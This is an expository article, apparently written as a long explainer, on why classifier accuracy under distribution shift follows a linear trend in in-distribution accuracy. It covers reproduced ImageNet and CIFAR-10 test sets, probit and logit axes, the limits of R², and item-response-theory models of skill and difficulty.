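# Why accuracy under distribution shift is often a linear function of in-distribution accuracy: the theoretical explanations

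## The linear trend that needs explaining

Accuracy on the line is an empirical regularity in machine learning. When researchers test many classifiers for the same task on both data like the training data and data from elsewhere, then plot one accuracy against the other, the points tend to fall close to a straight line. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. The training examples come from a distribution D, which depends on where and when the inputs were collected and how they were chosen and labelled. The classifier's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is its share of correct predictions on fresh examples from D. Its shifted accuracy, which many papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is its share of correct predictions on examples from a second distribution D′ for the same task.

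Classifiers are usually less accurate under distribution shift, as expected. The puzzle is why their in-distribution accuracy predicts their accuracy under shift so well, even when they have little in common beyond their training data.

### Two reproduced test sets

The basic tool is a scatter plot with one point per classifier, in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis, and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A classifier's vertical distance below the diagonal is the accuracy it loses under the shift, so a classifier that loses none lies on the diagonal.

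Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) drew such plots in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* while testing whether a decade of tuning on the same test images had produced classifiers that did well only on those images. They built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Following the original labelling instructions, they collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources. They then ran published classifiers on the new test sets, from methods older than modern neural networks to the best of 2018.

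All of the classifiers lost accuracy, and the losses followed a pattern. In percentage points, the fitted lines were

shifted accuracy = 1.69 × ID accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

shifted accuracy = 1.11 × ID accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

Recht and colleagues used resampling to compute 95% confidence intervals for the slope and offset of each linear fit. For CIFAR-10, the slope's interval was 1.63 to 1.76 and the offset's was −78.6 to −67.5. For ImageNet, the slope's interval was 1.07 to 1.19 and the offset's was −26.0 to −17.8.

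The table compares some of their classifiers with these lines. The last column gives the residual, the vertical distance of a classifier's point from the fitted line. Because the published coefficients are rounded, residuals can be off by about half a point.

| Benchmark | Classifier | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Value on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.6 | +1.9 |
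| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.4 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 76.9 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 72.0 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | +1.5 |
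| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | +5.3 |

Most of these residuals are far smaller than the drops, which run from 3 to 12.5 points. With only 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, sampling error alone is a point or more for most of the classifiers.

On both benchmarks, the residuals are near zero in the middle and positive at the two ends, so the points curve slightly upwards. The raw line also cannot hold everywhere. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes gets 10% on both CIFAR-10 test sets, but the formula would give it −56% on the new one. Recht and colleagues found a better fit after transforming both accuracies with the probit, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

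Both slopes exceed 1, so better classifiers lose less accuracy on the new images. On CIFAR-10 the drop shrinks from 12.5 points for the random-feature classifier to 2.9 for the best network. This answered the original question of whether years of tuning had merely fitted classifiers to the old test images. If it had, later classifiers would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, or nothing, but they gained more. As Recht and colleagues point out, this doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount, since that would lower the whole line without changing its slope.

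They preferred to blame the images, and a further experiment gives some support for this. They had recorded how many paid annotators picked each candidate ImageNet photograph as an instance of its class, and they assembled three test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the original selection rates (the one behind the ImageNet line above) and by 3.2 points on a set of photographs that at least 70% of annotators had picked. It rose by 2.1 points on a set of the most frequently picked photographs. All the images had correct labels. A detail of the cleaning process therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, but the classifiers still fell close to a line on each set.

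### How far the pattern extends

A reproduced test set is a mild shift, and most of the classifiers in that experiment were standard convolutional networks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models to test how much of the pattern holds outside those conditions. In the main experiments, each model was trained independently and only on samples from D, and the models differed in architecture, random seed, optimisation method and amount of training data.

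To measure how tightly the points follow a line, they used R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances from the mean shifted accuracy)

An R² of 0.995 means a typical residual is about 7% of the standard deviation of the shifted accuracies. At an R² of 0.44 it is about 75%, so the line doesn't help much in predicting any single model's shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues computed the values below on probit axes.

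| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduced test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another image source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the reproduced test set of 2019 | 0.996 | 219 |
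| YCB-Objects, rendered objects for estimating pose | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

The range of models on a single line is perhaps more striking than the range of shifts. Nearest neighbours, kernel machines and logistic regression follow the same trend on CIFAR-10.2 as deep networks. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings one at a time, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets as small as 1% of the full set. Each change moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99 in each case. Even a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes computed to cause errors, fell almost exactly on the CIFAR-10 line of Recht and colleagues. The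 main exceptions are some models that were also trained on other data.

R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread as well as on how far they fall from the line, so a few very weak models can make the fit look excellent. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *ODP-Bench* when working on a related problem, comparing models' true accuracies under shift with scores meant to predict them. In one case R² was 0.912 but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.475, because several models had accuracies far below the rest. Miller and colleagues deliberately include many weak models in the populations they test. This is a good way to test whether one line fits them all, but a high R² is then weak evidence of how two models with nearly equal ID accuracy will rank under shift.

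Some shifts gave no usable linear trend. In Camelyon17, classifiers detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance for two classes) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images lowered R² to 0.44. On iWildCam, where the shifted animal photographs come from camera traps in new places, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

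The pattern persists in later benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading datasets for testing classifiers under shift and found that most still display accuracy on the line. They regard this as a defect of the datasets, which in their view leave out the shifts most likely to hurt performance. The benchmarks are not a random sample of the shifts that classifiers meet in use, so the audit does not show how common the pattern is in practice. The strength of the correlation also varies considerably between shifts from the same original dataset. For self-supervised models, which do much of their learning without labels, *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, but roughly 0.6 when the second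 test set consists of artistic renditions, sketches or photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

Where a linear trend exists, it provides a baseline for measuring a classifier's effective robustness, which is its shifted accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 93.5% ID accuracy and 88% shifted accuracy. It loses 5.5 points under the shift, but the line fitted to raw accuracies predicts 85.3%, so its effective robustness is 2.7 points. This is a residual from a line fitted to other, ordinary models, and it is only as reliable as that line. Researchers usually compute it on transformed axes. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, treats its own fit as only a sensitivity check, because 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% cannot determine a line precisely.

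### Why the classical bounds do not predict a line

Learning theory had results on distribution shift long before these plots. Many of them take the form

|acc(D) − acc(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where acc(D) and acc(D′) are one classifier's accuracies on the two distributions and d is a distance between the distributions. The simplest version takes one step to prove. Let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any single event. "The classifier labels this example correctly" is an event, and its probability is the classifier's accuracy. So the two accuracies cannot differ by more than d.

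On the scatter plot, this bound confines every point to a band that extends a distance d above and below the diagonal. The band is wide for the reproduced CIFAR-10 test set. The random-feature classifier lost 12.5 points there, so d must be at least 0.125, ignoring sampling error. Even if d is exactly 0.125, a network with 93.5% ID accuracy, such as ResNet-110, could have any shifted accuracy from 81% to 100%. ResNet-110's actual shifted accuracy is 85.2%, a tenth of a point from the fitted line. The true distance may well be much larger than 0.125, because total variation takes the worst case over all events, including ones unrelated to any classifier's errors. Later bounds use distances that depend on the family of classifiers, which can narrow the band, but it remains centred on the diagonal.

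Miller and colleagues point out that such a bound makes shifted accuracy highly predictable only when it nearly equals ID accuracy. The observed shifted accuracies are highly predictable but clearly differ from ID accuracy. If extended upwards, the raw CIFAR-10 line would meet the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, at an ID accuracy of 105%, and the ImageNet line would meet it at 184%.

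A sharper bound of the same kind would not close the gap, because the bound holds for every possible classifier and the line does not. Suppose we change the answers of a classifier on the line, but only for inputs that are common under D′ and rare under D. Its shifted accuracy changes a lot while its ID accuracy hardly changes, so it moves off the line. Such classifiers are possible, but ordinary training on D doesn't seem to produce them, at least for the shifts in the table above.

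### What an explanation has to deliver

An explanation therefore has to assume something about the classifiers that training produces, the shifts that people test on, or both. The candidate theories make different assumptions and explain different parts of the plot.

The most basic thing to explain is why the trend is linear. The obvious reasons why better classifiers should stay better under a shift imply only a rising curve, because any rising curve preserves the ranking. Linearity also depends on the axes. Apart from special cases, a relation that is exactly linear in raw accuracy is curved after a probit transform, and vice versa, so a theory that derives a line must also derive the scale on which it appears.

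The line's slope and intercept also need explaining. The slope is 1.69 for one reproduced test set and 1.11 for another, and three selections from one pool of ImageNet photographs produced lines at different heights. A theory that leaves the slope and intercept free for each pair of datasets can fit any line. It would be much more useful if it tied them to some property of the shift that one could measure before testing the classifiers.

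The theory should also apply to the models that show the trend. Nearest neighbours and deep networks fall on the same line on CIFAR-10.2, and a proof about linear classifiers does not by itself apply to either. The theory must also allow for exceptions. On Camelyon17, two networks with the same 95% in-distribution accuracy can differ by 45 points at the new hospital, so any argument that implies a tight line for every shift and every trained model is wrong.

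## What probit and logit axes do to the plot

A sloping line on ordinary axes eventually leaves the range of possible accuracies, as the raw CIFAR-10 line did for random guessing. Miller and colleagues say this is why they stretch both axes with the probit before fitting a line. The logit stretches them in nearly the same way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used the logit for 204 ImageNet models and justified the choice by its good fit.

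### The two transforms

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The two transforms of an accuracy p are

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

logit(p) = ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

The probit and logit transforms both map 50% to zero, 0% to minus infinity and 100% to plus infinity. They are also symmetric around 50%, so 10% has the same value as 90% with the sign reversed.

| Accuracy | Probit | Logit | Logit / probit |
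|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.60 (limit) |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 1.98 |

The logit is thus roughly 1.7 times the probit. If we divide a logit by 1.7 and convert the result back to an accuracy with Φ, we get within one percentage point of the original accuracy. Multiplying both axes by a constant k turns the line z′ = uz + v into L′ = uL + kv, where L and L′ are the logits, so the slope doesn't change. The factor rises near 0% and 100%, and at 99.9% it is 2.24. But the ImageNet classifiers of Recht and colleagues have in-distribution (ID) accuracies from 21% to 83%, where the factor stays between 1.60 and 1.66, so their ID accuracies are almost the same on the two scales, up to a constant factor.

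The more important effect is that both transforms stretch the ends of the accuracy range. The step from 98% to 99% covers 0.27 probit units, compared with 0.03 for the step from 70% to 71%. A residual of one percentage point is therefore about nine times as large on the probit axis near the top of the range as it is near 70%.

### A probit line on ordinary axes

Suppose a classifier has ID accuracy a and shifted accuracy a′, with probits z and z′, and suppose z′ = uz + v. Converting back gives

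a′ = Φ(u · Φ⁻¹(a) + v)

This is a curve on ordinary axes. To find its slope, write both accuracies as functions of z. Since a = Φ(z), a grows at the rate φ(z), where φ is the normal density. Since a′ = Φ(uz + v), a′ grows at the rate u · φ(uz + v). Dividing one rate by the other gives the local slope:

da′/da = u · φ(uz + v) / φ(z) = u · exp((z² − z′²) / 2)

The second form follows because φ(z) is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The raw slope is therefore greater than u when ID accuracy is further from 50% than shifted accuracy, and less than u when ID accuracy is closer.

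If u = 1 and v is negative, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. The raw slope is 1 at z = |v|/2, where ID accuracy is as far above 50% as shifted accuracy is below it. The slope is greater than 1 for classifiers better than this and less than 1 for worse ones. The same probit line can therefore produce raw slopes above or below 1, depending on which classifiers we test.

The CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues are very close to this case. The line z′ = z − 0.45 passes within half a percentage point of all five CIFAR-10 classifiers tabulated earlier, and z′ = 0.97z − 0.32 does the same for the five ImageNet classifiers. The next table compares the residuals from these lines with those from the published raw lines, in percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the probit lines, because I fitted them roughly to these ten classifiers alone, while the raw lines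 were fitted to all of the classifiers tested.

| Benchmark | Classifier | ID accuracy | Residual, raw line | Residual, probit line | Raw slope of the probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 | 2.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet | 88.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 1.55 |
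| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | +1.1 | +0.1 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 1.27 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | 1.20 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.14 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | +1.5 | +0.4 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | +5.3 | −0.4 | 0.82 |

The untransformed accuracies show the predicted change in slope. Shifted accuracy rises by 0.93 points per point of ID accuracy from Fisher vectors to AlexNet, by 1.01 from AlexNet to VGG-19, and by 1.18 from VGG-19 to PNASNet.

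The raw slopes are 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, but on probit axes they are about 1.0 and 0.97. Most of the raw difference arises because the CIFAR-10 classifiers are closer to 100% accuracy, where the curve on raw axes is steep. Better CIFAR-10 classifiers also lose fewer percentage points under the shift, but on the probit scale they all lose about 0.45. A theory that works on this scale has to explain u and v, and the raw slope of 1.69 then follows from the classifiers' accuracies.

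The choice of axes also affects effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), which studies image classifiers trained with captions, describes the usual calculation. It fits a line to the logit-transformed accuracies of reference models, converts the line's prediction back to an accuracy, and subtracts that from the model's measured accuracy under shift. The result is in percentage points, but the baseline is a curve on raw axes. PyramidNet with AutoAugment appears to have 1.9 points of effective robustness when the line is fitted on raw axes, but none when it is fitted on probit axes.

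A probit line assumes that a classifier that is perfect on the original distribution is also perfect on the shifted one, because the curve runs through (0, 0) and (1, 1) if u is positive. Extrapolating the published raw lines gives such a classifier 96.3% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 90.8% on the new ImageNet ones. Neither extrapolation is well supported. If some of the shifted test images had wrong labels, for example, even an ideal classifier would score below 100%, and the probit line would be wrong near 100% accuracy.

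### How much the transform improves the fit

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares several fits for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the reproduced test set. It uses 66 of the 67 models that Recht and colleagues evaluated, leaving out one of the three Fisher-vector models.

| Fit | R² | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| One line on raw axes | 0.988 | 0.044 |
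| One line on probit axes | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| Two line segments on raw axes | 0.997 | not given |

The unexplained share of the variation falls from 1.2% to 0.2% when the axes change. The two R² values aren't directly comparable, because one describes variation in accuracies and the other variation in their probits, so the drop in the largest residual is probably the better guide. The fit improves on both measures, and Miller and colleagues also found that the trends across their datasets were substantially more precise on probit or logit axes.

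The close probit fit is weak evidence that something Gaussian produces the trend, although simple generative models with normally distributed difficulties or inputs do predict an exact probit line. Mania and Sra fitted two straight segments on raw axes and obtained an R² within 0.0004 of the probit fit's (third row of the table). Their analysis assumes no normal distribution and bounds how far any model can deviate from a line when models share most of their errors. With suitable parameters, its lower bound on shifted accuracy closely follows the probit curve. They suggest that the good probit fit may be a "fortuitous consequence" of models lying near that bound.

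They put the join between the two segments at the sixth least accurate model. The great majority of the models therefore fit a single straight line well on raw accuracy axes, and much of the evidence for a bend comes from a few weak models. Many smooth curves that bend gently upward would pass through the same points, including the curve that a straight line on logit axes becomes on raw axes.

However, a probit line has two free parameters, while two joined segments need four (two slopes, a height and the position of the join). Matching the segments with half as many parameters favours the probit as a description. It is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because a logit line also has two parameters.

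Mania and Sra also raise the possibility that two-piece trends are more common than probit-linear ones, and cite a case from Taori and colleagues. ImageNet-A consists of photographs in 200 classes, all chosen because a particular ResNet-50 network had misclassified them. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to the chance level of 0.5% on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The trend bends sharply even on logit axes, so Taori and colleagues fitted it in two pieces. The bend arises because the images were selected using one network's errors, and no fixed transformation of the axes could be expected to remove it.

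### What a high R² can hide

R² depends on the spread of accuracies, which the experimenter largely controls. Recht and colleagues list 34 CIFAR-10 classifiers with their accuracies on a class-balanced version of the new test set. A line fitted to the untransformed accuracies of all 34 has an R² of 0.99. If we keep only the ten ranked 11th to 20th, whose ID accuracies run from 95.0% to 96.6%, R² falls to 0.54, even though the shift is the same. With 2,000 test images, the standard error of a shifted accuracy near 90% is about 0.7 points, and the ten shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so sampling noise could account for much of the scatter.

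For this reason, a tolerance in accuracy is more informative than R². Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for certain shifts, every model trained only on the original distribution by minimising average training loss has a shifted accuracy within one percentage point of the probit curve. This claim is much stronger than a high R², and a single model could refute it. However, it is hard to check on the new CIFAR-10 images, because the 95% confidence interval for ResNet-110's accuracy runs from 83.5% to 86.7%.

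Failed models can inflate R² as well. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Californian census records to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on records from elsewhere. They trained each configuration twice, once on the original table and once on text embeddings, numerical vectors that a language model computes from a written version of each record. Many classifiers trained on embeddings collapsed, meaning that each predicted the same class for everybody. Such a classifier's accuracy is the share of that class in each test set, so all classifiers that collapsed to the same class fall on a single point.

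In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 62% of the configurations collapsed on both test sets. R² was much higher for the embedding-trained group than for the table-trained one, although the classifiers that had not collapsed were far from a line. Most people in the Puerto Rican data belong to the lower-income class, so the collapsed classifiers appeared to be among the most accurate. Replacing accuracy with the F1 score, which is more sensitive to errors on the rarer class, exposed part of the problem, but Mattioli and colleagues still found spurious correlations. Plotting the individual models and checking how often each predicts each class would reveal the collapse, which R² cannot show.

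The probit scale magnifies sampling error near 100% accuracy. On the new CIFAR-10 images, the 95% confidence interval for PyramidNet is 94.5% to 96.4%, about half as wide as the interval for the random-feature classifier, which is 71.1% to 75.1%. On the probit scale, PyramidNet's interval is the wider one, at 0.20 compared with 0.12. The most accurate models are therefore the noisiest points on a probit plot, but an ordinary least-squares fit gives them the same weight as the rest. A new state-of-the-art classifier that seems to leave the line may have classified only a few more or fewer images correctly than expected.

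At the low-accuracy end of the plot, a probit line generally misses the point that represents random guessing. Guessing among C equally common classes gives an accuracy of 1/C on both test sets. With ten classes, however, the line z′ = z − 0.45 maps an ID accuracy of 10% to a shifted accuracy of 4%, and with two classes it maps 50% to 33%. The points for real classifiers should therefore bend away from the line as their accuracy approaches chance.

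With a thousand classes, chance accuracy is 0.1%, and the gap between the line and the guessing classifier is negligible in percentage points. But the probit scale magnifies small differences at such low accuracies. The distance from 0.1% to 0.5% is about the same as from 50% to 70%, so a few models with near-chance accuracy can raise R² considerably.

Miller and colleagues deliberately construct classifiers that depart from the trend by mixing a trained classifier with random guessing. The mixture uses the trained classifier's answer with probability p and otherwise picks one of the C classes at random. Its accuracy on each test set is a weighted average of the trained classifier's accuracy and 1/C, so as p varies the mixture traces a straight line on raw axes from (1/C, 1/C) to the trained classifier's point. This line is generally curved on probit axes, so the mixtures leave the trend.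 Mixing ResNet-110 half and half with guessing gives 51.8% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 47.6% on the new ones, where the probit line predicts 34%. The mixtures have no practical use, since guessing lowers both accuracies, but Miller and colleagues knew of no other models that departed substantially from the trend on these shifts without training on other data.

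## One skill per classifier and one difficulty per example

A very small set of assumptions is enough to produce an exact probit line. Recht and colleagues proposed them in the discussion of their reproduced test sets. Every classifier has a single number s, its skill, and every example has a single number τ, its difficulty. The difference between the two fixes the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = Φ(s − τ)

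A classifier has a 50% chance of being correct on an example whose difficulty equals its skill, 84% if the example is one unit easier, and 16% if it is one unit harder. Within a test set, difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

A trained network normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same photograph, so we can read the "chance" Φ(s − τ) as the share of examples of difficulty τ that the classifier gets right. It can get one example right and another of the same difficulty wrong because they differ in features that a single difficulty number leaves out.

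### From skill to a line

The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over the difficulties in the test set. To find it, let ε be a standard normal variable independent of τ. By definition, Φ(s − τ) is the probability that ε is below s − τ, which is the probability that τ + ε is below s. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, and this one has mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

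accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

and the probit of the accuracy is simply (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

Now take two test sets, with difficulty parameters μ₁, σ₁ for the original and μ₂, σ₂ for the shifted one. The in-distribution (ID) probit z gives the classifier's skill, s = μ₁ + z√(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the formula for the shifted probit z′ removes the skill and leaves

z′ = uz + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

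The slope and intercept depend only on the two test sets, so every classifier is on the same line, whatever its architecture. This result depends mainly on the assumption that a classifier has the same skill, s, on both test sets. Its design and training affect its accuracy only through s, which cancels when one accuracy is written in terms of the other.

Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration of how a small change in the data could lower accuracies a lot and still preserve a linear relation. They warn that it "should not be seen as the true explanation". They call the choice of Φ somewhat arbitrary and say that several other simple families of response functions would give the same kind of line.

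### Harder examples and more varied ones

The simplest shift adds the same amount to the difficulty of every example. Only μ changes, so u = 1 and the shift affects only the intercept. Suppose σ is 1 on both test sets and μ rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with skill 1 has an ID probit of 1/√2 = 0.71, or 76.0% accuracy, and a shifted probit of 0.5/√2 = 0.35, or 63.8%. With skill 2, accuracy falls from 92.1% to 85.6%. Both classifiers lose 0.35 on the probit scale. On ordinary axes, the better one loses 6.6 points and the weaker one 12.2, so the line through the two has a slope of about 1.35, even though the shift makes every example harder by the same amount for both classifiers.

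The next table adds two shifts in which difficulty also becomes more varied.

| Test set | μ | σ | Accuracy, skill 1 | Accuracy, skill 2 | u | v | Raw slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 76.0% | 92.1% | | | |
| Harder | 0.5 | 1 | 63.8% | 85.6% | 1 | −0.35 | 1.35 |
| More varied | 0 | 2 | 67.3% | 81.4% | 0.63 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Harder and more varied | 0.5 | 2 | 58.8% | 74.9% | 0.63 | −0.22 | 1.00 |

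A larger σ flattens the probit line because it adds very easy examples, which both classifiers get right, and very hard ones, which both get wrong. If μ stays the same, the line pivots about the 50% point, so classifiers above 50% lose accuracy and those below it gain. In the last row the two effects combine, and the line meets the diagonal at an ID accuracy of 27%. Classifiers below that accuracy should do better on the shifted test set, even though its examples are harder on average. The raw slope in the same row is almost exactly 1, so on ordinary axes all classifiers would appear to lose the same amount of accuracy.

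A shifted set with less varied difficulty steepens the line. If μ rises to 0.5 and σ falls from 1 to 0, u is 1.41 and classifiers with more than about 89% ID accuracy do better on the shifted set, because their remaining errors on the original set were on its hardest examples and the shifted set has no examples that hard.

Under this model, the probit lines fitted earlier to ten of the tested classifiers show how difficulty changed between the original and reproduced test sets. For CIFAR-10, z′ = z − 0.45 means that average difficulty rose by 0.45√(σ² + 1) and the spread of difficulty did not change. For ImageNet, z′ = 0.97z − 0.32 means that average difficulty rose by about a third of the original √(σ₁² + 1), and that this quantity itself grew by 3%. If the model is right, difficulty rose nearly uniformly across examples in both reproduced test sets.

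The plot can't show how large σ is, because only the total σ² + 1 enters the formulas. The same line could come from examples of almost equal difficulty with a lot of unexplained variation, or from examples of widely different difficulty with very little unexplained variation. Telling these cases apart requires measurements on individual images.

The model also leaves the source of μ unexplained. If the only evidence that the new images are harder is that classifiers do worse on them, "greater difficulty" just restates the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues had one independent measure of difficulty, the rate at which annotators selected each photograph. Across their three new ImageNet test sets, average accuracy rises with the average selection rate, which was 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. But the original images had an average rate of only 0.71 in the same experiment. By this measure they should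 have been the hardest of the four sets, yet classifiers did far better on them than on the set at 0.73. The selection rate evidently captures only part of what makes an image hard for a classifier, and the part it misses is large enough to account for the whole drop in accuracy between these two sets.

### The same formula in the theory of school tests

The accuracy formula is much older than image classifiers. It belongs to item response theory, the branch of statistics that models how a person's ability and a question's difficulty determine the answer. Lawley (1943), in *On Problems connected with Item Selection and Test Construction*, assumed that the probability of passing a question rises with ability along a normal cumulative curve, later called the normal ogive. Each question has a difficulty, the ability at which half of the pupils pass. It also has a power of discrimination, which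 sets how steeply the curve rises there. Lawley gave all questions the same discrimination, 1/σ₀, and let their difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ₁². A pupil of ability x then has an expected share of correct answers of

Φ((x − m) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

Recht and colleagues use the same formula, with classifiers in place of pupils and skill measured in units that make σ₀ equal to 1.

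Lawley applied the formula to an intelligence test of 100 questions that 249 children aged about eleven had taken. He estimated σ₀² at 1.26, σ₁² at 0.44 and the mean difficulty at 0.045. For a child of ability 0.825, the formula gives Φ(0.78/1.30) = Φ(0.60), an expected score of 72.6. Rescaled so that σ₀ is 1, the difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.59. Most of the variance in the denominator comes from σ₀², the uncertainty in a child's answer to a single question.

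Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, derived a more general result. As the number of questions grows, the share a person answers correctly approaches a fixed, increasing function of ability. This holds for any mix of difficulties and discriminations, provided that the questions have only one ability in common. Scores on two long tests of the same ability therefore fall on a curve with no scatter. The assumptions about normal distributions and equal discriminations are needed only to make that curve a straight line on probit axes.

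The other classic form is logistic. In Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, the probability of a correct answer is

AB / (1 + AB)

where A is a positive number for the person and B one for the question. Writing A as eˢ and B as e^(−τ) turns this into Ψ(s − τ), where Ψ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. The logit of the probability is then exactly s − τ.

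Rasch valued the model because it separates ability from difficulty. A person's total of correct answers contains all the information about their ability A, so anyone can compare persons without knowing how hard the questions were or assuming anything about how abilities are distributed. For classifiers, this would mean that two networks with equal accuracy have equal skill, whichever images each got right. The derivation of the probit line also depends on the distribution of difficulties in each test set.

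Machine-learning researchers have applied both models to classifiers instead of pupils. *Item Response Theory based Ensemble in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the normal ogive to weight the classifiers in an ensemble, and *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020) uses the Rasch model to relate a classifier's ability to the difficulty of its examples.

### The logistic version is only nearly linear

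If we replace Φ(s − τ) with Ψ(s − τ) and keep normal difficulties, the average over a test set no longer has a simple formula. The sum of a logistic variable and a normal one is neither logistic nor normal, so in general the plot is not exactly straight on logit or probit axes.

The departure is small, because the two curves nearly coincide after the rescaling by 1.7 described earlier. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a textbook chapter on test theory, cites the inequality

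|Φ(x) − Ψ(1.7x)| < 0.01 for all x

An average of errors below 0.01 is also below 0.01. The logistic model's accuracy is therefore always within one percentage point of

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1.7²))

which does give an exact probit line, with 2.89 in place of the 1 in the slope and intercept. To compare the two versions directly, multiply every skill and difficulty in the worked example by 1.7. The normal model gave 76.0% and 92.1% before the uniform shift and 63.8% and 85.6% after it. Numerical averaging of the logistic model gives 75.9% and 91.7% before, and 63.8% and 85.3% after.

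The logistic and normal versions differ noticeably near 100% accuracy, where one percentage point matters more. When skill is far above almost every difficulty, the logistic chance of an error is close to e^(τ − s), and its average over the test set is about e^(μ + σ²/2 − s). The ratio of shifted to ID error therefore approaches the same constant for all excellent classifiers. In the normal version with u = 1 and a negative v, the ratio keeps growing as classifiers improve. On the new CIFAR-10 images, errors rise by a factor of 1.9 for the random-feature classifier and 2.8 for PyramidNet with AutoAugment. The larger ratio for the better classifier fits the normal version, but it also fits a logistic version in which the ratio has not yet reached its limit. Choosing between them would take classifiers with far fewer errors and a shifted test set large enough to count those errors reliably.

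For a uniform shift, the choice of response function hardly matters in principle. Let H be the cumulative distribution function of τ + ε, where ε and the difficulties τ can have any distributions. ID accuracy is H(s). Adding d to every difficulty changes accuracy to H(s − d), so the trend is a straight line with slope 1 when both axes are transformed by the inverse of H. The probit is the right transform when τ + ε is normal. Otherwise the trend bends on probit axes, by an amount that depends on how far H is from a normal distribution function.

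### Violations that bend the line
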